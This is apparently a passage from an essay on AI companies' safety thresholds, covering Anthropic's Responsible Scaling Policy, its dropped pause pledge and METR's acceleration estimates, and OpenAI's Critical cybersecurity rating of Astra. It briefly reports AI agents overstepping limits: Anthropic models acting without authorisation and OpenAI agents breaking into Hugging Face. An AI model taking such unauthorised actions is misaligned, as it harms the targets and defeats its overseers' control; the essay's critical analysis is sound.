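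People may also say they are too uncertain to commit when they are really worried about looking foolish. Yudkowsky suggests checking for this by imagining that everyone else shared your probability and agreed on how to respond to it. If acting would then feel easy, a lack of evidence wasn't holding you back.

### Anthropic's thresholds

A company can commit in advance to a specific action when a threshold is crossed, so that its staff don't have to check whether anyone else is worried before acting. Such rules are probably the closest thing AI has to a fire alarm. Companies have mostly written them for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than for AGI.

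Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In May 2025 Anthropic acted on one of these thresholds by activating its third level of safeguards, which includes filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without being certain that the model in question had crossed the threshold. However, the company could afford the safeguards and could keep developing and selling its models.

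On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the thresholds would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but they had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Yudkowsky had predicted something very close to this in 2017.

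Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That objection has some merit, but competition was foreseeable in 2023. If the pledge was meant to depend on what other companies did, Anthropic could have included that condition then.

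In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, though he gave it credit for saying so in advance. The company withdrew the pledge before it had announced that any model required a pause. That is better than ignoring the threshold once it was reached, but a promise does little to fix behaviour if its maker can cancel it as the test approaches.

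Anthropic now publishes goals instead of hard commitments, and grades its own progress. In February it set a goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The goal had a clear test and a deadline, but Anthropic judged the result itself and had not promised to do anything in particular if it failed.

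Anthropic has since paused some training and releases anyway. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after it emerged in late July that its models had acted without authorisation in two incidents. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no safety problem had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

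These pauses may do more good than the old pledge did. But Anthropic had not said beforehand what would trigger them, so outsiders can't check whether it paused when it should have. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he gave no test for when that belief should change.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of progress, and even this numerical test is hard to apply. METR's best estimate was 1.9 times the baseline pace, just below the threshold, but the top of its interval was 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which left out some unreleased models. METR also warned that progress in the baseline period might have been unusually slow, which would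 make the acceleration look larger.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. When a measurement is this uncertain, whoever writes the rule has to decide in advance whether to act on the best estimate or the highest plausible one. A precautionary rule that used the highest plausible estimate would already require action here.

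### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a similar set of rules. In the 2025 version, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Later that month it said it had also paused some training for two weeks. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

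OpenAI did part of what it had promised. It tightened its controls while it was still unsure, and it restricted the dangerous abilities when it released the model. But OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and it had a product waiting to be released.

It is also hard to tell how much the threshold influenced OpenAI's decisions. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls after that whatever its rules were. Anthropic also stopped some of its training that summer, although it had dropped its pledge to pause five months earlier.
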